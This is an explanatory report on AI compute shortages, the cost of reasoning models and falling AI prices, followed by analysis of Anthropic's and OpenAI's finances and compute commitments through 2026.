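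Better chips reduce the problem somewhat. OpenAI's power use rose about 9.5-fold over those two years, while its compute rose about 17-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, so its compute per watt rose nearly 1.8-fold. Power shortages haven't stopped the largest data centres from growing. The record for compute in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

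Public opposition may slow the approval of new sites. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes protests over electricity prices and water use. Many candidates in the US elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres, and Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Neither source counts the projects that opponents have delayed.

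### The predicted compute crunch

Customers have already noticed the shortage. Anthropic has cut usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at quieter times, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

To find out whether this would get worse, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce. It supposed that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, were running Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of these two activities determines how long a batch of requests takes:

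time per batch = the longer of calculation time and data-moving time.

In an idealised version of the calculation, a rack of 72 GB200 chips handles B requests together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds and moving the data takes 869 + 0.5B. Most of the 869 milliseconds goes on reading the model's parameters from memory once for each new token, which takes as long for one user as for several hundred. With 100 requests, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so most of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. Adding requests uses more of it until B reaches 869. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, and larger batches bring no further gain.

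Epoch AI then corrected for the lower speeds that chips reached in 111 real tests, and estimated an output of 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion for 25,000, and only 500 million for 128,000. Programs that write software often send very long requests, because they include code and the record of earlier steps. A supply of chips that is ample for short questions can be far too small for these programs.

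For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or some engineers at Apple. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4x a year, while its indicators of demand have grown about 10x a year. If these rates hold, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9x a year (10/3.4). Starting from a supply of 6 billion tokens a second, demand would catch up in less than five months at the high estimate (ln 1.5/ln 2.9) and in just over three years at the low one (ln 30/ln 2.9).

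The tenfold growth is also a poor measure of unmet demand, because it comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed. Supply must have kept up with those requests, presumably through more efficient software and smaller models. Capacity to run the largest models on long tasks may still run short. Epoch AI expects the price of those models to rise and ordinary users to move to cheaper ones, which are improving so fast that they should soon match today's best.

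At OpenAI, serving more customers doesn't seem to have left less compute for research, though researchers may well have wanted more. Research's share of the company's compute fell to about half in 2025, but total compute grew about 4.5-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. Half of the later total is more than twice what OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2024.

### Why inference capacity outgrew compute

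In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year (90% interval 4.2x to 5.1x), while compute had grown only 2.6x. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI compared all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all sold up to the second quarter of 2026. It measured compute as the maximum number of 8-bit operations the chips can perform. For the capacity to run agents, it estimated how many requests the chips can serve at once, where each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

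The two rates can differ because agents depend heavily on memory. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, but it has to read them each time it produces a new token. With Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so a request of 262,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes. A rack of GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of memory, which leaves room for about 1,400 such requests after half a terabyte is set aside for the model's parameters. A GB300 rack, with 20.7 terabytes, has room for about 2,200. The extra memory raises the number of requests a rack can hold by more than half, even if its chips do no more operations a second.

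Newer chips also move data and exchange it with one another faster, and they can calculate with less precise numbers, which take up less space. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, provided about 73% of the world's agent capacity in mid-2026 but 50% of its peak compute. For the same peak compute, Blackwell chips could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many agents as all other AI chips (73/27).

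This growth eases the predicted crunch but does not remove it. It is faster than the 3.4x that Epoch AI had expected in May for a fixed model and request length, but well below the 10x growth in tokens processed. It is also growth in the hardware's potential output, and in a test with a newer model, Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved about half the estimated output.

This rate is unlikely to last. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, to have about 2.2 times the agent capacity of the GB300, whereas the GB300 had eight times that of the H200. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6x a year if the additions grow only 3.3x. Because much of the gain came from larger and faster memory, a continuing memory shortage would also slow this kind of progress.

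### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the supply of chips grows, as long as they can take over chips from other users. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. This quickly gave Anthropic a lot more compute without adding to the world's total. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

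Epoch AI measures each developer's compute in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. If chips go into service three months after they are sold, the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of that total, and all five developers had about 38%. If chips take six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to 51%.

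If a group of developers has a share s of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor g a year while the world's grows by w, its share multiplies by g/w each year. It reaches 100% after

years left = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g/w).

OpenAI's compute has grown about 4x a year. World compute tripled in 2025, but the comparison of mid-2025 with mid-2026 described above gives only 2.6x. If the developers keep growing 4x a year, the results from the end of 2025 are:

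| Developers | Share, end of 2025 | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 5.9 years (late 2031) | 3.9 years (late 2029) |
| All five | 38% | 3.3 years (spring 2029) | 2.2 years (early 2028) |

The dates are upper limits in one respect, since developers won't get all the world's compute. Social media companies will still need chips to choose what their users see, and other businesses will run their own models. If OpenAI and Anthropic could take at most 80%, they would reach their limit in 3.4 years instead of 3.9. The estimate for all five developers is less certain, because Epoch AI doesn't know how fast compute has grown at Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory. The result also depends heavily on how much faster the developers' compute grows than the world's. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed to 3x a year while the world grew 2.6x,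 they would need almost 12 years to reach 100%.

Once developers can't enlarge their share, growth of 4x a year would require spending on AI hardware and data centres to rise about 2.7x a year (4/1.49), if chips' price-performance improves 1.49x a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI notes that $1 trillion is already almost 1% of the world's output, and concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

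### Forecasts of a slowdown

Epoch AI had made a different argument for a slowdown, based on supply-chain delays. Nobody knows how much profit a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait for the products to earn money before deciding on the next. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year to the wait, because the developer needs new data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories, and these delays accumulate over successive rounds of investment.

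When Epoch AI made this forecast, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expected it around 2035. Training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because developers could assign more of their compute to training. Epoch AI was much more confident that there would be a delay than about its length, and accepted that waits might lengthen by only a few months per tenfold increase.

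The argument depends on investors waiting for results, and so far they haven't waited much. Understanding AI reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, and that analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027. Four of the five now invest more than their operations bring in. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, both faster than the 2.2x in the forecast. Developers who rent chips also avoid part of the wait, because cloud companies start building before they know exactly who will use the data centre. If revenue disappoints, those companies can cut orders for later years much faster than they can cancel buildings already under construction, so a slowdown could begin well after the disappointment.

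The supply data don't yet show a clear slowdown beyond the one that followed the surge of 2023. Growth in the compute added each quarter may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

Satariano and colleagues report a projection in which the number of AI chips in the world doubles about every nine months, from 20 million to 200 million by the end of 2028. The starting figure matches Epoch AI's count of H100 equivalents, so it probably describes computing power, not the number of physical chips. The projection extends the recent trend and assumes that supplies of memory, packaging and electricity will all keep pace.

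Even the pessimistic forecasts allow for growth in compute. If spending on AI hardware stopped rising, companies would still buy new chips every year, and each dollar would buy more compute. At the recent rate of improvement, the world's compute would eventually grow about 1.5x a year, before subtracting old chips that wear out. Developers whose compute now grows 4x a year would then need almost three and a half years to get a 4x increase (ln 4/ln 1.49).

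## The cost of running models that reason at length, since 2024

Since 2024, many AI answers have taken more computing power to produce, which makes a shortage of it matter more. Before answering, reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1, generate a chain of thought that can run to thousands of tokens. They generate one token at a time, so a chain 30 times as long costs roughly 30 times as much.

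Developers teach models to reason this way with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. RL follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model but pays for the chain of thought on every request, so extra customers lower the training cost per request but not the reasoning cost.

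In the first section's example, a $500 million training run added half a cent to the cost of each of 100 billion requests. If the computation for each request costs another cent, the average cost is 1.5 cents. Doubling the training cost raises the average to 2 cents, but extra customers would bring it down again. If the model instead reasons 30 times as long, the average rises to 30.5 cents, and extra customers can't bring it below 30 cents because each request still needs that much computation.

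### How much longer reasoning contributed

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate the gains from RL at a given answer length from the gains from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. The gap between this line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's answer length, is the gain from RL alone. The rest of the improvement came with longer answers.

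| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH benchmark, the longest reasoning chains were about 30 times the length of the older model's answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half the gain to RL, because the new model did better even with its reasoning switched off. But Ord points out that the new model still wrote about twice as much as the old one in that mode. His own split between RL and longer reasoning covers only one pair of models. It also attributes to longer reasoning gains that required RL too, since RL taught the model to use long chains.

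Gundlach and colleagues looked at the most cost-effective models between April 2024 and November 2025 and estimated how much slower scores would have risen if the price of running the benchmark had stayed the same. Progress would have been about 50% slower on GPQA Diamond but only 15% slower on OTIS Mock AIME, where Ord found the largest contribution from longer reasoning. The two results are compatible because Ord measured only the switch to a reasoning model. Longer reasoning can supply nearly all of the gain from that switch and still explain little of the progress over 19 months, if later models reach the same scores at lower cost.

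### Ten thousand times the training, or a hundred times the thinking

Instead of paying for longer reasoning, a developer could spend more on reinforcement learning (RL) and spread that cost over all its customers. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this would soon become impractical. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. In one, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was roughly half as large, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases to match the gain from inference. By this reasoning, 10,000 times as much RL improves the score about as much as 100 times as much inference.

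Small differences in the slope change the figure considerably. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL, and at that rate the 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times as much RL. A later chart for OpenAI's o3, which Ord read as a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, gives about 7,400 times.

RL had nevertheless been good value, because developers started with so little of it. The table shows how the total training cost changes when RL grows tenfold at each step and pretraining stays the same.

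| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5x |

Toby Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as tripling the length of its reasoning. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord expected other developers to reach that level soon, after which longer reasoning would be the only practical way left to turn more compute into capability.

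How soon a developer stops adding RL also depends on how much people use the model. Raising RL from 100% to 1,000% of pre-training adds 4.5 times the existing training bill, while tripling the length of reasoning instead adds twice the existing inference bill. More RL is therefore cheaper if the developer will spend more than 2.25 times as much on inference over the model's life as it has spent on training, which could be true of a popular model. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost ten times as much for the same benefit, so heavy use would delay the limit Ord describes but not remove it.

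Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the RL evidence was thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, at far smaller scale, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase as an older one. If o1's slope doubled, RL would be as effective as inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of the cost. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that, for problems a model can already solve by reasoning longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL. But RL also lets a model do some tasks that it could not have done before, however long it reasoned.

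### Bigger tasks or more effort per task

Longer reasoning is affordable as long as the AI's work costs less than a person's. METR lets a model keep working until its results stop improving, whatever the cost, so the time horizons described earlier don't show whether the AI is cheaper. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), therefore calculated an hourly cost by dividing the price of having an AI agent do a task by the hours a skilled person would need. He took the figures from a METR chart of performance against spending.

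At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 per task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $240 per task. The longer tasks therefore cost about 25 times as much, though they were less than three times as long. On 1.5-hour tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half of them.

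Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep rising. But the chart covered few models, and he suspected that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Running a model can cost more simply because it is doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates this from paying more for the same task. Suppose an old model does a one-hour task for $6, which is 5% of the $120 an engineer would cost. If a new model does an eight-hour task for $48, it costs eight times as much but still only 5% of the human cost, and developers could repeat that kind of progress indefinitely. If the new model instead costs $60 for a one-hour task, that is half the human cost,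 which leaves little room for another such increase before it costs more than the engineer.

Redwood Research expects a model's cost relative to a person's to stay low on short tasks and rise steeply as the model nears its limit. Near the limit, eight times the inference might only double the length of task that the model can do. Its relative cost would then quadruple with every doubling, from 5% of an engineer's cost to 20%, 80% and 320%. Redwood suspects that better models in 2025 mostly extended the range of tasks that AI could do cheaply. It makes an exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on far more inference relative to human cost. Redwood's charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that this happened.

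### How long the cost lasts

Epoch AI accepted that a new ability can be expensive at first but doubted that it stays expensive. Developers reduce the cost by training small models to imitate a large model's reasoning (distillation) and by training models to reason more briefly. Newer chips and software also make each token cheaper. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, equivalent to about 5x a year (3^(12/8) = 5.2). Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5–10x a year.

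If the AI's cost starts at k times a person's and falls by a factor g each year, it matches the person's after

years = ln k ÷ ln g.

o3 costs $350 an hour, which is 2.9 times the engineer's rate. Half its attempts fail, so each success costs about 5.8 times as much as the engineer. That gap would close in 13 months if prices fell by a factor of 5 each year, or in 9 months if they fell by a factor of 10.

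Ord may still be right that the gap between what AI can do and what is worth paying for will widen. If the hourly cost of the newest abilities tripled every year while the cost of any given ability fell fivefold, each year's new abilities would take about 0.68 years longer to become affordable than the previous year's (ln 3 ÷ ln 5). Affordable abilities would still grow exponentially, but the cost of inference would slow their growth to about 60% of the rate of the best ones (1 ÷ 1.68).

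Better data could settle much of this. For each new model, METR could publish the lowest cost of completing a task at the model's time horizon, as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. If that share stays constant, Redwood is right about larger tasks, and if it rises, Ord is right about effort. Ord has since asked whether a model gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time. Resolving the dispute over RL would require training curves with labelled axes, which developers treat as confidential. No measurement will settle whether longer reasoning makes a model more intelligent or, as Ord puts it, only gives it more time, because that depends on what "intelligent" means.

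### Why estimates of falling prices differ

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token for a fixed benchmark score | About three years to 2025 | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a whole benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
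| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance | Since 2023 | 13x |
| Zhu, per token | List prices across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x |
| Zhu, per task | List price times tokens used, adjusted for capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Epoch AI tracked prices per token and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. But if a token becomes 40 times cheaper and the new model writes eight times as many, an answer is only five times cheaper. Epoch AI now considers this price series poor evidence about reasoning models.

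Gundlach and colleagues calculated cost by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. They found that cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on OTIS Mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they had so few prices that the interval includes a rise. On GPQA Diamond, cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the best-scoring group of models, but only 1.7 for the worst-scoring group.

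To see what caused the decline, they looked separately at models that anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to these models, so their prices should be close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, they attributed the 5.3x decline to factors of about 1.2x from stronger competition, 1.4x from better hardware and 3.2x from better methods. On OTIS Mock AIME, competition contributed about 2.5x. Competition can't lower prices any further once developers' margins have shrunk as far as they can. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of input tokens was falling almost twice as fast as the price of output tokens. A chain of thought consists of output tokens, so the price of reasoning was falling more slowly than an average of the two prices suggests.

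Epoch AI published its estimate of 13x a year in September 2026. For each level of performance, Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. The estimate therefore reflects what a well-informed buyer could save, and most customers may save less.

The slowest estimated price decline comes from a price index of the kind that statistical agencies use. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly changed in price, so almost all of the fall came from better models that sold for about as much as the ones they surpassed. When the study left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training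 data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated fall shrank to about 29% a year.

Part of the gap is expected, because an average over the whole market should fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest sufficiently capable model. But even that price fell by only 1.6x to 2.3x a year per token in Zhu's data, depending on the capability required. The gap also depends on the period, since Zhu's index fell only in 2025 and was roughly flat from January to July 2026, when inference capacity was short and chip rents had risen. Prices per token also leave out any saving from shorter reasoning.

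A price per completed task would include that saving. Zhu's first version, in August 2026, gave such a price, but Zhu withdrew that result in November. Zhu had taken the number of tokens each model used per task from a single measurement that summer and applied it to all the earlier months. The data are compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13x figure, so they can't contradict it.

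Suppose a task costs $100 today. After two years, it would cost $4 if prices fell 5x a year and $1 if they fell 10x a year. At Zhu's rate, it would cost about $36, assuming the model used as many tokens as before. But Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3x to 18x more expensive each year, so a customer who always wanted the best available result would pay more over time. Even at 3x a year, the $100 would become $900 in two years.

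### What it costs to test a model

Developers and outside researchers face the same rising costs when they test the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. They also report that one run of SWE-bench Verified now costs thousands of dollars for some models, and that testing how well GPT-4 handles very long texts cost $5,000. The average cost of testing has stayed level or risen, even though reaching any given score has become much cheaper, because evaluators keep testing larger models that reason for longer.

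Gundlach and colleagues argue that the cost of running models on long tasks slows research, since developers need reliable feedback on every change they make to a model. It also affects RL, which requires the model to attempt huge numbers of problems. The researchers don't measure the delay, but even a simple comparison can be expensive. To distinguish a model that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 52% of the time, a researcher needs about 5,000 independent attempts from each. At 10 cents an attempt, the comparison costs $1,000. At $525 an attempt, which is what o3 cost on a 1.5-hour task (1.5 × $350 per hour), it would cost more than $5 million. Detecting a difference half as large would cost four times as much, because it takes four times as many attempts.

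A frontier developer with billions of dollars for research can afford some comparisons of that size, but not one after every small change. It can use shorter tasks for routine checks and save the long ones for the finished model, but it may then miss changes that matter only on long tasks. For releases, time may be a bigger problem than money. A METR evaluation takes a week or two, and cheaper tokens would not shorten that much because most of the time goes to repairs and checks. That delay is short compared with the months a developer spends on a new model.

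Academic groups are much less able to adapt to these costs, especially if a study compares many models on several benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues say that the expense has shifted independent testing towards private companies such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data. They recommend that anyone who reports a benchmark score also report the cost of obtaining it.

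## Who pays for AI development, since 2023

Customers, investors, lenders, and the companies that sell chips and computing power provide most of the money for frontier AI. Outsiders could only guess how much each contributed until October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US market regulator. The filing includes the prospectus that a company must publish before it sells shares to the public.

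### Anthropic's accounts

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025:

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| of which serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
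| of which free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| of which training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool and doesn't disclose the split between uses, so the last two compute rows are estimates. Tom's Hardware counted the whole cost of serving customers as compute, although some of it may not be, and assigned the rest of the compute spending to research and internal use.

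Between early 2025 and early 2026, customers took over most of the cost of Anthropic's research from investors. In early 2025, the company's revenue covered half its compute bill, and investors paid for the other half, along with salaries and all other expenses. A year later, revenue was 1.8 times the compute bill. Serving costs, partners' fees and marketing took about a third of revenue, which left nearly $11 billion, far more than Anthropic spent on compute for research. After staff and other expenses, it still had an operating loss of $693 million, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier.

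Much of the improvement came from timing. Anthropic buys its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill didn't rise when demand surged, and wouldn't fall if demand collapsed.

The headline loss for the half-year was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The newsletter thezvi points out that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used only $9.4 billion since its founding in 2021. That figure understates the cost to investors, though, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which reduces existing shareholders'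 stakes.

Anthropic added its third-quarter results on November 2. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47% to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. According to the research firm Sacra, compute costs rose faster than revenue, to $9.86 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this mainly to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. The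 short-notice compute made up about half of the quarter's compute costs.

Despite the slowdown, Anthropic sold shares at $83 on November 18, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of this went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares began trading on November 19 at $111.50.

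### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has filed for a share sale confidentially and postponed the listing to 2027. Its results for 2024 and 2025 became public in another way. A journalist saw its audited accounts and published the main figures, and the *Financial Times* verified them independently. According to Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion:

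| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (mainly serving customers) | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

OpenAI's reported net loss of $38.5 billion is a poor guide to its business because it includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' stakes and leaves out losses that OpenAI assigned to other owners. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, puts the loss without the charge at about $8 billion. But the full net loss, including the losses assigned to other owners, was $60.35 billion. Subtracting the charge from that figure leaves $18.8 billion, which is much closer to the operating loss.

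OpenAI's finances in 2025 were closer to Anthropic's that year than to Anthropic's in 2026, which look far stronger. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.3 billion on compute, or 63 cents of revenue for each dollar spent. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that compute spending at $6.8 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, presumably most of it for compute, and had 76 cents of revenue for each of those dollars. Investors covered the difference at both companies.

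### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has signed contracts for much more compute than it uses today. Published totals vary widely, mainly because the contracts commit it in different ways. Some require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the chips: $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Others set a maximum, such as a deal with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, that could cost up to $120.5 billion. From early 2027, either side can end that deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is also leasing Google-designed chips from Broadcom for about $161 billion over five years. It can only estimate the cost of some further capacity, because this depends on what suppliers deliver.

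| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $441 billion | The part of seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel |
| $475 billion | Six of those contracts, without the Broadcom leases |
| $518 billion | Minimum spending over ten years, in an earlier draft of the filing |
| $630 billion | All seven contracts, at their minimum or cap |
| $782–807 billion | The seven contracts, an AMD deal and estimated payments for more Google-designed chips |
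| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | The same total, November 10 |

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, got the lowest figure by taking 70% of $630 billion. The $475 billion is from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and matches the sum of the six cloud contracts that Tom's Hardware lists. Adding the Broadcom leases gives $637 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion. Tom's Hardware then added the two deals without fixed amounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the $518 billion to a Reuters report from September.

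Anthropic left its total blank in the first version of the filing. The figure it supplied in November is higher than the others even though it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without fixed amounts, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes. Anthropic must therefore have counted roughly $260 billion of agreements that it either hadn't described in October or signed afterwards.

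### Whether revenue will cover it

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The second figure is about $106 billion a year. Tom's Hardware calculated a similar $103 billion a year by spreading the five largest deals over their terms.

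Costs other than compute took about a third of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, not counting the donation charges. If that share stays the same, then

revenue needed = compute cost ÷ (1 − 1/3),

which comes to about $160 billion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Sales would have to average about twice that rate until 2030.

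Anthropic can also draw on savings. It held about $132 billion at the end of September and has since raised about $105 billion from the share sale and a separate sale of shares to suppliers, for a total of about $237 billion. The table compares that total with the gap between committed payments and the revenue left for compute.

| Average yearly revenue to 2030 | Left for compute by the end of 2030 | Gap | Savings minus gap |
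|---|---|---|---|
| $160 billion | $453 billion | None | $237 billion |
| $81 billion (no growth) | $230 billion | $222 billion | $15 billion |
| $40 billion (half) | $115 billion | $337 billion | −$100 billion |

So Anthropic could just about meet its obligations to the end of 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing now, but not if revenue halved. This test is rough because it assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its existing contracts and that its other costs shrink along with revenue, though salaries might not. According to Understanding AI (2026), annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and the test would give a similar figure if Anthropic kept signing contracts.

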